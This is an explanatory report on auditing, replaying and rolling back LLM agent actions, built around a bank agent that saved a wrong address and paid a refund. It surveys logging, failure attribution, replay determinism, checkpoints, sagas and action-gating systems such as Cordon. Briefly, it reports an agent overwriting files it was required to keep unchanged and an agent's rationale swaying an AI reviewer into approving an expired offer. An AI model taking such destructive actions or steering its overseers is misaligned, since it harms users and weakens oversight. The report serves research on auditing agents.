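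### Missing reasons

A state store can show that the address is B without showing why. Keeping only the current state is therefore not enough, but an event log can record some of the reasons.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a design in which agents propose changes and a central component, which can see the whole state, accepts or denies them. Each decision produces exactly one entry in an append-only ledger. Suppose two agents share a $100,000 budget, and one proposes to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. The budget covers either payment alone, but not both. The central component accepts the first proposal, denies the second and records that it would have broken the budget rule.

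An investigator can learn a lot from such an entry, especially about attempts that never changed any data. However, the entry explains the decision on the proposal, not why the agent made it. Sterling also acknowledges that the system will enforce a badly written rule. If the bank's rule accepted any address with a valid postcode, the ledger would correctly record that the change to B passed, but the entry would be nearly useless to an investigator.

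To learn the agent's own reason for an action, an investigator has to read the text the model received and produced. The customer's message and the tool results limit the possible explanations, whatever reason the model gave.

### Fields the designers did not foresee

A log's schema, the list of event types and fields the log can contain, reflects what its designers thought would matter. If the customer mentioned in the chat that "my nephew is typing this for me", the remark could be the first sign of fraud, but few banks would have a field for it. A transcript preserves such remarks without anyone having to foresee them.

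ESAA's event schema lost detail between its first project and its second. The first used 15 event types, including one for writing a file. The second used five, mainly to track tasks from waiting to claimed to complete. Dos Santos Filho argues that a reader can infer the file writes from the sequence, but a reader can infer only that an agent probably wrote something between claiming a task and completing it, not what it wrote. Adding the missing type later would not fill in the old entries, and Nakajima describes changes to event types as a continuing operational burden.

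The proposition by Nian and colleagues about missing fields states this problem formally. Let F be the set of fields needed to check a rule, such as the refund's amount, payee, approver and expiry time. For every step s₁ to sₖ that could bear on the rule, let R(s) be the fields about that step that the log preserves. A verdict of "comply" or "violate" requires:

F ⊆ R(s₁) ∪ R(s₂) ∪ … ∪ R(sₖ)

The condition requires every needed field to appear somewhere in the relevant entries. If the log never records the expiry time, the combined set on the right lacks a member of F, so the verdict is undecidable. This completes the proof. Nian and colleagues admit that the result is not deep, but it has large practical consequences because many rules can depend on the same field. If four of the bank's ten refund rules need the expiry time, leaving it out reduces the share of decidable rules to 60 per cent.

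The condition is slightly too strict. Suppose a rule requires every refund to be below 1,000 euros and have a manager's approval. A refund of 5,000 euros breaks the rule whether or not a manager approved it, so an auditor can reach a verdict without the approval field. The condition is also too weak to guarantee an answer. If a run contains two refunds and the log has an expiry time only for the first, the combined set includes that field, but an auditor cannot check the second refund.

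The proposition applies to transcripts as well as event logs, but a transcript is more likely to contain some trace of a missing field. For example, the manager may have typed "fine, but only today", which no program would recognise as an expiry time but an investigator could.

### Finding the failed step in a transcript

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can locate the cause of a failure from transcripts. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents into a dataset called Who&When. Experts labelled each failure with its decisive error, the earliest action whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the bank's run, if the agent misread B in the customer's message, failed to notice when checking it and then saved it, the misreading would be the decisive error.

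Three experts spent about 84 hours in total on the labelling, or nearly half an hour per failure, and each was initially unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that such labels are often ambiguous, since identifying the decisive step may require substantial expertise. Some answers marked wrong in these tests may therefore be defensible.

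Zhang and colleagues tried giving a model the whole transcript at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a method can name the right agent and still pick the wrong step, because one agent may act many times. A bank with a single agent already knows which agent was responsible, so only the step accuracy is relevant.

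Later methods do considerably better. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the dependencies between steps, and *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out irrelevant detail before using a model to identify the cause.

| Method | Runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best initial results, Zhang and colleagues | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| *FALAT* | Automatically generated systems | 68.0% | 46.0% |
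| *FALAT* | Hand-crafted system | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* | All | 72.3% | 50.0% |

The figures in the last row are averages over a dataset of mostly easier cases. According to *SIRCA* (2026), Who&When has 126 relatively short runs from automatically generated systems and 58 longer runs from the hand-crafted system, which are more like a long working session. *FALAT* came within five steps of the decisive error in up to 53.4 per cent of the longer runs, and even an approximate location like this would spare an investigator most of the reading.

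Part of the progress comes from newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, without special search, found the exact step in 38.8 per cent of the short runs and 18.9 per cent of the long ones. Structured analysis also helped. On another dataset, AgentErrata, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28 to 31 per cent step accuracy with this approach, against 2 to 4 per cent for a model given the whole run at once.

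The transcript doesn't state many of the links between an agent's steps. *DeFA* (2026) infers which steps used information from earlier ones and traces the failure back along those links. Its stated weakness is that a missed or mistaken link can lead to the wrong answer, especially in long runs. An event log can record the links as they arise, so the investigator doesn't have to infer them. A pointer such as ActiveGraph's shows what triggered an event, but somebody still has to decide which event was the mistake.

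### What fuller records add

Shah and Kathrotia tested this idea on 240 runs. Their harness records every transfer of data between stores or agents. Besides detecting the planted faults, their program tried to trace each of the 120 faulty runs to the step that caused the fault.

| Record available | Faults traced to the correct step |
|---|---|
| Standard tracing | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |
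| Full transfer records | 98.3% |
| Full records without the links between pieces of content | 48.3% |
| Full records without approval data and snapshot identifiers | 65.0% |
| Full records without the before-and-after comparison of rewritten text | 83.3% |

The links matter most, which fits the results on Who&When. The full records are a form of event log, so the experiment provides little support for storing only the current state.

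The 98.3 per cent is not comparable with the scores on Who&When, because Shah and Kathrotia planted faults that match what their schema records, such as an approval reused after a rollback or a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions. They planted six kinds of fault, 20 of each. The tool-call log's 16.7 per cent equals 20 of the 120 faulty runs, the same number as one kind of fault, so the score would probably change if the mix of faults did.

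In a fairer test, one team would design the schema and another would choose the faults. The second team could include a fault involving the customer's nephew, because no field in the schema describes him. The existing experiment does support the narrower conclusion that recording a link or an approval makes faults involving it much easier to trace.

The extra records took little time to write and little space to store. Over 20,000 calls, seven of the eight kinds of transfer took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to record, and compaction, the eighth, took 81.6. The average record was 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would produce about half a megabyte. These figures exclude the full text of messages, which the harness stores separately, and checks that need a language model, such as whether a summary has preserved an instruction in different words. Without those checks, the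 program traced 91.7 per cent of the faults.

### When the logs are missing

An investigator sometimes has only the finished text. An employee may have pasted an agent's answer into a report or an email, and the logs may belong to another company or no longer exist. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for recovering which agent wrote which part of a text.

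A language model chooses each token from a range of likely candidates. One method gives each agent a secret key that shifts those choices too little for a reader to notice. An auditor who holds all the keys later slides a window along the text, scores each stretch against every key and looks for the points where the best match changes.

With four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right one. Language models given only the text and the number of agents assigned less than 33 per cent correctly. The researchers also removed the agents' names from Who&When transcripts and tested how well existing methods could identify the agent that had caused the failure. Accuracy was between 0 and 4.2 per cent without the names, and between 21.5 and 24.5 per cent with the recovered identities. Accuracy in identifying the exact step that caused the failure improved much less,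 from 3.2–10.3 per cent to 4.5–14.7 per cent.

The bank would have to install the method before the agents write anything, and every agent would have to use it. Heavy rewriting gradually destroys the signal, and the method doesn't protect against someone who deliberately removes or forges it.

If several of the bank's agents had helped write the email to the customer, the method could help show which one wrote the sentence confirming B, but not whether the manager approved the refund or whether the payment went through. If the email never mentions A, no analysis of its wording will recover the old address.

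## Replaying an agent run

When a customer disputes what an agent did, an engineer may offer to replay the run. Replay means processing a recorded run again, either to rebuild its state or to re-execute its steps. Suppose the bank's agent changed the address and paid the refund on 24 November 2026, and the customer complained on 1 December. The bank can apply the logged events in order, without using a model, to rebuild the customer's record as it stood before the change. It can also run the agent again on the same message, which shows what the agent does now.

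If an auditor asks the model why it chose address B, the model generates a new answer from whatever the harness gives it, rather than replaying the run. If the harness gives it the transcript, the model has the same evidence as the auditor. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a set of tests on financial agents, treats a written rationale as output, not as verified access to the model's computation.

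Such text can still affect a review. In one of those tests, an agent proposed granting an expired referral offer, and two AI reviewers judged the proposal. One reviewer allowed it in 18 of 20 trials when the input included the agent's rationale, and in 1 of 20 when it didn't. The other reviewer never allowed it. This was a single selected task, and removing the rationale also shortened the input. Even so, an auditor would be wise to read the log before any explanation.

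### Why the same prompt can lead to a different action

A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software chooses one. A setting called temperature controls how random that choice is. Identical prompts often give different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software takes the most likely token.

Replaying an agent run can produce different output partly because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and batch size affects the order of the additions. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), says nearly all hosted models are nondeterministic mainly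 because load, and therefore batch size, varies. Fixing the seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, makes those choices repeatable but doesn't remove the numerical differences (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sends every request alone to rule out the influence of other customers, and still finds differences when the server reuses earlier computations. Agents are especially likely to encounter this because each model call repeats most of the previous one.

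The numerical differences are tiny and usually harmless. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly affect token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the bank's model is almost evenly split between changing the address and asking the customer to confirm it, a tiny difference can decide which it does, and a different choice changes the conversation from which every later step starts.

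Providers may also put a new version behind an unchanged model name, according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026). The bank may not be able to request temperature zero either. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists the temperature setting as removed from the October 2026 version of the company's interface, which returns an error if a request includes it.

A bank that runs its own model has more control. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) observed that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed. For servers that handle several requests at once, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. This can reduce throughput. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56 per cent fall when a single request that needed determinism joined a batch, because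 the whole batch had to use the slower method.

### Serving recorded results

To reproduce the original run, the bank therefore has to use the model's recorded outputs instead of calling the model again. It also has to use the recorded tool results. The customer database now contains B, so a new lookup would return B where the original returned A, and a new payment call could refund the customer twice.

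ActiveGraph, Nakajima's event-sourced system, hashes each model request, including the instructions, messages, model name and tool definitions, and records the hash with the response. During replay, the harness code runs again, and ActiveGraph returns the recorded response whenever a request's hash matches a recorded one.

Changing one word of the instructions changes the hash. In ActiveGraph's permissive mode, the default when loading a run, the software then makes a new model call, so the result mixes old and new outputs. In strict mode, it compares the new events with the recorded ones and reports the first difference. An auditor should ask which mode the bank used.

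*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that replays chosen steps from the record and runs the rest live with new code. If a bank adds a check that blocks refunds soon after an address change, it can feed the recorded model outputs through the new code and see whether the payment stops. On six recorded failures, these tests failed with the faulty code and passed once it had a safeguard. The benchmark used simulated model calls, so it doesn't show how a live model would respond to the new check.

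### Seven meanings of replay

Products use the word "replay" loosely. *NovaFabric* (2026), a recorder for agent runs, has five replay modes, and three of them execute nothing. Its "exact" mode only reports whether a run had the fixed environment and seeds that an exact rerun would need.

Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, distinguishes seven claims that people make when they say a run "replayed".

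| Meaning | What the claim covers | Example from the bank's run |
|---|---|---|
| Byte | The stored file is identical | The log's hash equals the one the outside witness stored on 24 November |
| Trace | The events and their order are the same | A copy in another format still lists the lookup, address change, approval, refund and email in that order |
| Projection | The events produce the same state | Applying the events up to the lookup gives address A |
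| Path | The sequence of model calls, tool calls and actions is the same | A new run also looks up the account before changing the address |
| Decision | The conclusion is the same | A new run also decides to pay the refund, perhaps after different checks |
| Execution | The code can run again on recorded results, with no live calls | The harness processes the recorded payment confirmation and pays nothing |
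| Environment | The outside world matches the record | The ledger shows one payment of 500 euros |

A log may be identical to the original byte for byte and still lack a tool result that the code needs to run again. Even a complete log can't establish the state of the environment, such as the balances in a ledger, so somebody has to check the ledger itself.

Execution also depends on the order in which the harness handles events. In Nakajima's example, two components react to the same event, and one writes 1 to a field while the other writes 2. The final value depends on which component writes last. If the system always uses the same order, replays will be consistent and the problem will go unnoticed until an engineer changes the queue or runs the components in parallel.

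### Nakajima's check of 5,540 logs

Engineers can also fork a run by copying its log up to a chosen cut point and continuing from there as a new run. Nakajima tested every possible cut point in 5,540 public logs, which contained 311,756 events. A log with n events has n + 1 cut points, so there were 317,296 in total.

Where the bank cuts its log determines what the fork can safely do. If the cut comes before the refund request, the fork has no refund in its history. If it comes between the request and the confirmation, the payment may or may not have gone through, so the fork can't safely continue. If it comes after the confirmation, the fork can continue only if the software returns the recorded result and never repeats the payment. The external requests in the logs Nakajima tested were model calls.

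| Position of the cut | Cut points | Can the software rebuild the state? | Can the fork continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first model request | 160,076 | Yes | Yes |
| After a model request, without its response | 36,251 | Yes | No |
| After a recorded response | 120,969 | Yes | Only by serving recorded results without new calls |

The software could therefore rebuild the state at all 317,296 points, but a run could continue unconditionally from only about half of them, because at those points it had not yet made any external request. Even for those points, the result assumes that the outside systems match the retained part of the log, which the test didn't check, and that no external action was hidden among event types the software treated as internal.

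The logs included 121 forks that the system had made. All 16,625 events copied into them matched the originals, which is good evidence that ActiveGraph copies logs correctly. None of these forks started after an external effect such as a payment, so they provide no evidence about that case. In a separate test, one fork started after a recorded call to an offline stand-in for a model, and the software returned the recorded result without making a second call.

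Nakajima built the runtime he tests, and it produced all the logs, which contain synthetic experiments rather than business records. He does report results that count against his own system, giving every log the lowest of his five grades for replay evidence, partly because proof that the runs had passed verification was stored outside the logs.

### Repeated decisions and repeated paths

Replaying a run from recorded results cannot show whether the agent would make the same choice again. Testing that requires running the model live several times. Khatchadourian (2026) did this in *Replayable Financial Agents* with synthetic compliance alerts and faulty financial data. In an early version of the study, each model handled each of ten cases eight times at temperature zero.

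Determinism was the percentage of cases in which all eight runs matched, measured separately for the decision and for the sequence of tools. Accuracy was measured by comparing the most common decision with the expected one.

| Task and model | Same decision | Same tool sequence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Alerts, Claude Opus 4.5 | 90% | 100% | 70% |
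| Alerts, Claude Sonnet 4 | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Faulty data, Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 | 40% | 40% | 80% |

Qwen, a small model that ran locally, made the same decision on each of the ten alerts every time it ran, but got six of them wrong. Khatchadourian argued that regulated firms should still put determinism first, because an examiner may ask whether the system would classify a flagged transaction the same way again. Khatchadourian also conceded that an error the agent repeats every time can do more harm than an occasional one if reviewers miss it. The bank can more easily diagnose an agent that misreads an address every time, but that agent is no safer to use.

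The early version also included a measure of faithfulness, meaning how well a model's claims matched the evidence it was given. Determinism correlated with faithfulness at r = 0.45 across 51 configurations, so each accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The configurations were tested on writing database queries, summaries and answers from retrieved documents, not on acting as agents. The current version, from October 2026, omits the correlation and describes the logged faithfulness score as only a label match. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that an agent with more repeatable output follows the evidence more closely.

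The current version uses 2,957 recorded runs. In one configuration, the agent made the same decision in every trial for 84 per cent of cases, but used the same tool sequence in every trial for only 26 per cent. In some compliance cases, the agent used the same tools but changed its decision.

Khatchadourian tested newer models in July 2026, running each of 100 synthetic cases three times. For each case, the agreement rate was:

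agreement = runs with the most common result ÷ all runs

If three runs all escalate a case but take three different paths, decision agreement is 1 and path agreement is 1/3. After excluding cases with invalid records, the average rates were:

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Tool names, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Tool names, arguments and results, in order | 51.5% | 45.0% |

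In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in all three runs and escalated each time. In one run, its search for past fixes returned nothing. In the other two, a slightly different search term returned a record of 50 earlier cases, all escalated. An auditor who compared only decisions or tool names would have missed this difference. The strictest comparison exaggerates some differences, though, because it counts a reworded explanation as a new path.

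Comparing runs with one another also can't reveal gaps that all their records share. Khatchadourian deleted either the first tool call or all tool calls from the records of 48 runs, and the damaged records still agreed perfectly with one another. Comparing them with a separate record, which the software wrote as each tool finished, exposed every deletion.

### What each compliance question needs

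| Question about the bank's run | Meaning of replay | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone altered the log? | Byte | A trusted copy of the hash |
| What happened, and in what order? | Trace | A complete event log |
| What did the agent know when it changed the address? | Projection | The model's exact input, or the events to rebuild it |
| Did it make the required checks? | Path, as originally recorded | Tool calls with arguments and results |
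| Would the new payment check have stopped the refund? | Execution | Recorded model and tool results, and the new code |
| Would the agent do the same again? | Decision, and path if the checks matter | The same model, repeated live runs and simulated tools |
| Did the customer receive the money once? | Environment | The payment ledger |

An auditor can determine what the agent knew from the state of the model's input, without needing a working model. That input may differ from the bank's records. If compaction had removed the account lookup, A could have been in the database but not in the model's input.

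Testing whether the agent would do the same again requires many runs. Even if eight runs out of eight match, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true match rate extends down to 63 per cent, according to Khatchadourian's study. The tools must also return what they returned on 24 November, or the test will measure the effect of changed data as well as the model's variability.

The logging and record-keeping rules for banks, brokers and high-risk AI systems mostly cover records of what happened, so they don't require a firm to make an agent repeat its decision on demand. The draft Annex 22 for drug factories comes closer to requiring this, because it allows only models that return identical outputs for identical inputs.

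### A model withdrawn before the complaint

Suppose the bank's agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Anthropic's own interface. Requests to that model now fail because Anthropic withdrew it on 30 November 2026, six days after the disputed run and one day before the customer complained. Anthropic had announced the retirement on 30 September.

The bank can still check the log's hash, read the events, rebuild the earlier address and run the harness on recorded results. It can no longer use that interface to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would write B again. A permissive replay would also fail as soon as a changed prompt triggered a new call to the unavailable model.

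The bank could rerun the message on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement. A correct response would give the bank some evidence about how the new model will handle future customers, but it wouldn't show whether the old model's error was a rare accident. Asking the new model to explain the old one's choice would produce even weaker evidence, because it would be interpreting another model's transcript.

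The old model may remain available elsewhere for a while, since Amazon Bedrock and Google's service for Claude models set their own retirement dates. A rerun there would be better evidence than a rerun on a replacement model, but not a perfect substitute for one on the original service. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently across providers, which is consistent with differences in how the providers format prompts and store the models' numbers.

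Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again, but that doesn't give the bank access to them now. An organisation that runs an open-weight model can keep its own copy, along with the serving software, settings and suitable hardware.

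This problem will recur because records are often kept longer than models stay available. Claude Sonnet 4.5's identifier is dated 29 September 2025, fourteen months before the model's retirement, but American brokers must keep client communications for three years. The problem also affects researchers. Claude Sonnet 4, which Khatchadourian tested, became unavailable through Anthropic's interface in June 2026, and Claude Opus 4.5 will follow on 22 January 2027.

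Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. A bank could use that time to rerun cases already in dispute many times with simulated tools and store the results. It could also run a fixed set of address changes through the outgoing model to measure the model's error rate, for use in complaints that arrive later.

The bank may not need to rerun the agent for this customer. If the address in the agent's tool call differs from the one in her stored message, the agent introduced the error, and the bank has to correct her record whether or not a rerun would repeat it.

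## Methods of rolling back agent actions

To correct the customer's record, the bank has to undo part of what its agent did. Software makers use "undo" for four operations: rewinding the agent's conversation, restoring a checkpoint, running a compensating action, and holding an action back until a person or program confirms it. If the bank picks the wrong one, the mistake could remain in the database even though the agent no longer has any trace of it.

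### Four operations called undo

| Operation | What it changes | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Rewinding the conversation | The messages the model receives on its next call | Address B, the payment and the email |
| Restoring a checkpoint | Everything the checkpoint covers, including changes that other people have made since | Everything outside the checkpoint |
| Running a compensating action | The current state, through a new entry that puts back A or offsets the 500 euros | The original entries, and anything people did because of them |
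| Holding an action back | Whether the action happens at all | Any action the harness has already released |

If the bank rewinds the conversation to just before the address change, the model's next input will contain address A from the account lookup, while the customer database still contains B. The agent may then reason correctly but from the false assumption that the database contains A.

Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, takes a snapshot of the user's project folder at each prompt. Its rewind command restores both the folder and the session to a chosen prompt. It also reverts edits the user made by hand, deletes files created since the snapshot, and permanently removes the later session history. To keep a record of the error it is correcting, a regulated firm would have to export that history before rewinding.

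### What a checkpoint covers

*Safe to Resume?* (2026) sorts agent checkpoints into three levels.

| Level | What it saves | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Framework state | The conversation and the agent's progress through its task | Files and running programs |
| Workspace | Files in the agent's working folder | Running programs and files elsewhere |
| Whole machine | Files, memory and running programs | Systems outside the machine |

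An agent usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its commands do not affect the host computer. E2B, which rents out sandboxes, briefly pauses a sandbox to save a snapshot of its files and memory, and a developer can later start several copies from that snapshot. *Planarian* (2026) saves a sandbox's running programs with one tool and its files with another.

A product's name does not reliably indicate what it can restore. Docker, a widely used program for running isolated software, can save a container's files with its "commit" function, but *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that this does not save the running programs. An agent rolled back this way while debugging a program would recover its files but lose the debugging session.

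None of the three levels covers the bank's customer database, payment system or mail server, because these systems run outside the agent's sandbox. The bank could restore the database from its own backup, but that would also erase other customers' genuine changes. An agent checkpoint is mainly useful to the bank for getting the agent working again.

### AgentRewind's paired snapshots

Some systems restore the conversation and the files separately, so the two can end up at different points in the run. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, avoid this by saving them as a pair before each decision the model makes:

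dₜ = (cₜ, sₜ)

Each checkpoint records the model's context and the state of the working folder at one step. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier checkpoint from a list that summarises each step, and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and context from that checkpoint and adds the note to the context. It reads earlier model outputs and tool results from its log, so a rewind does not repeat actions taken before the checkpoint.

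In one test, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomy files and catalogue a set of images, including six deliberately damaged files that had to stay unchanged. The catalogue program had a setting that "repaired" damaged files by overwriting them, and the agent used it. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals, and it met nine of ten requirements. An agent that restarted from the beginning recovered the originals but lost its library repairs each time, and had met eight requirements after 26 restarts. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the step before the catalogue, kept its repairs, changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

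Zhuang and colleagues compared versions of the system on 82 engineering tasks, using the model GPT-5.4.

| Version | Tasks completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% | 81.4% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% | 94.3% |
| Without restoring files | 43.9% | 63.5% |
| Without restoring the context | 65.9% | 77.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% | 69.4% |

An agent that rewound its conversation but not its files completed fewer tasks than one that never rewound. Changes from the discarded attempt remained in the folder, but the steps that made them were no longer in the agent's context. This is good evidence against treating a conversation rewind as an easy form of rollback.

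The overall gain of 25.6 percentage points is probably higher than most users would see. Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks themselves and chose ones in which ordinary operations can destroy something a later step needs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing collection of command-line tasks, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7 to 83.1 per cent. The test software also notified the agent each time it failed a requirement. The bank's agent received a confirmation when it saved the wrong address, so it would have had no reason to rewind.

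AgentRewind restores only the working folder. It cannot undo network requests or calls to outside services, which include every action in the bank's run that matters to the customer.

### Crab's comparison of recovery methods

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, tested how much of a sandbox an agent needs after a crash. For each of three agents, they took 100 tasks that the agent could solve without a crash, replayed the recorded runs and crashed each at a random point. They then counted how many runs still finished correctly.

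| Agent and test | Conversation only | Conversation and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow CLI, Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the files was enough for SWE-bench tasks, which only require a correct change to a program's code. Terminal-Bench tasks often depend on programs running in the background, which a copy of the files doesn't include. An organisation therefore has to know what its agent's work depends on before it can choose what its checkpoints should save.

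A live model can sometimes repair the damage when a rollback restores the conversation but not the files. In a smaller test with 50 tasks, agents given this partial rollback finished 6 per cent of runs in replay and 28 per cent when a live model could react to the missing files. The live model's repairs could also make matters worse. When the rollback restored both the conversation and the files, the live model finished 34 per cent of runs, compared with 48 per cent in replay.

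Saving a sandbox's entire state after every step makes rollback possible, but it slowed one agent's tasks by up to 3.78 times when 96 sandboxes shared a computer. A system called Crab monitors the operating system and saves only what has changed. It didn't need to save anything after 70 to 87 per cent of steps, and its run times stayed within 1.9 per cent of those of crash-free runs.

Crab monitors the operating system because tool calls often don't show what they changed. In the recorded Terminal-Bench runs, 60.4 per cent of tool calls were shell commands, and a command such as `python arbitrary_script.py` might change a hundred files or none. An investigator with only the conversation log can see that the agent ran the script but can't work out what to restore.

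These experiments cover crashes, where the operator wants to restore the latest good state. To recover from a mistake, someone must first find the step that went wrong and choose a checkpoint before it.

### Sagas and compensating actions

A database transaction is a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. A long transaction can hold data that shorter ones are waiting for. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones that each finish on their own. If the series can't be completed, the database runs compensating transactions to make up for those that have already finished.

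A saga has steps T₁ to Tₙ, and each step Tᵢ has a compensation Cᵢ. If every step works, the database runs:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If step Tⱼ fails, it runs:

T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

Suppose a travel agent books a hotel and then a flight, but can't book a car because none is available. It cancels the flight first and then the hotel. The car booking needs no compensation because a failed transaction changes nothing. Reverse order matters when a later step relied on an earlier one, because the software then undoes the dependent step first.

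Other processes can see a saga's intermediate results. If transaction T₁ changes a customer's address from A to B, another department could print B on an envelope before the compensating transaction C₁ restores A. A compensating transaction may also not fully reverse the original one, for example if a hotel charges a fee for cancelling a booking.

A standard saga runs its compensations when a step fails. In the bank's case, the agent changed the address, paid the refund and sent the email successfully, and the complaint came a week later. A person therefore has to start the compensations and decide which ones to run. If the refund was proper, running all of them would take money from a customer entitled to it.

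Rollback is harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem, because undoing one agent's work may require coordination with other agents that have acted in the meantime.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of agents. Each operation has a compensation, and the system stores the information needed to run it: the operation's inputs and outputs, its status, the agent's stated reasons, and a graph of which operations depend on which. If a flight booking fails, the graph shows which hotel and train bookings to cancel and which can stay.

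The record sits outside the models because they can lose track of what has already happened. In one of Chang and Geng's examples, friends were collecting wedding guests from an airport when a traffic alert arrived at 1 pm. The model DeepSeek R1 made a new plan in which a driver set off for the airport after the alert, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that made a similar error with bookings might cancel one that didn't exist or leave a real one in place.

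Chang and Geng tested models from early 2025 on four planning problems. They describe individual schedules but don't report success rates over repeated runs, and the agents made no real bookings. The examples support keeping the record outside the model, but they don't measure how reliably SagaLLM compensates for a failed action.

### GoEX

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than to check the action beforehand. Waiting to judge the result is only safe if they can undo it, so GoEX pairs each action with an undo action. Developers can supply the pairs, or a language model can write them.

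GoEX offers two ways to undo database changes. With "reversal", the software makes the change at once and stores a second command that should undo it. With "versioning", it leaves the database transaction open until the user accepts the change or rolls it back. Versioning guarantees that the change can be undone, but the open transaction can make other users wait. This makes it impractical when an error may surface much later, such as when a bank customer complains a week after her record was changed.

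Reversal works only if the undo command is correct. GoEX can test a model-written undo command by running the action and its reversal on a small imitation database. The model writes that database too, so the same misunderstanding could affect both the command and its test. Patil and colleagues accept that model-written undo commands come with no guarantee, and let the model "be wrong at most once" before the system records that the pair of action and undo command doesn't work. One failed reversal may do little harm for a chat message but could be expensive for a payment. Developers who need a guarantee can restrict the agent to pairs they have approved in advance.

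For actions that cannot be undone, such as sending an email, GoEX instead limits the possible damage. A user might let an agent read email but not send it. Patil and colleagues describe a design and a working program but report no measured success rate.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction and holds back its effects until the end. It makes file changes in a separate copy that only the agent can see, and puts outgoing actions, such as messages, in an "outbox". It then checks the task as a whole. If the task passes, Cordon applies the file changes and releases the outgoing actions. Otherwise, it discards both.

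If a refund at the bank followed an address change, a check at the end of the run could stop it before the money left. Cordon also limits each human approval to one action, one destination and a set period, so the manager's approval of the refund could not cover the new address.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, such as one in which an agent reads a log containing a password and then sends a summary to a chat channel. Without protection, the agent completed the harmful action in all 45. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14 beforehand, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed these workflows around the kinds of violation Cordon's rules describe, so the result is weaker evidence about risks that no rule covers, such as a wrong but plausible address, which could easily pass.

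Having a person approve every flagged task raised the average time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. On small sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

The researchers also compared Cordon with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, on five kinds of failed run, with three trials of each.

| Method | Median differences left behind | Runs that could continue |
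|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 |

Git's restore and reset commands left behind files that Git wasn't tracking. Adding the clean command removed those files but didn't repair changed file permissions. The list of files can therefore look correct after a rollback even when the system is unable to continue.

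Cordon's guarantee ends when it releases an action, after which it keeps a record for audit and compensation. It also can't control tools whose effects it doesn't detect.

### Planning the reversal before the action

People can work out some reversals afterwards from what the agent did. If it paid 500 euros, they know how much to reclaim. But they can't work out an old address from the one that replaced it, or recalculate the values in a deleted database column. To make email deletions reversible, GoEX suggests copying each message before deleting it.

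The software has to save the old value when it writes the new one, because a value recorded in the conversation log from an earlier lookup may be out of date by then. If the database saves the old value in the same transaction as the change, it records what the agent overwrote, and a crash can't leave the database with the new value but no record of the old one.

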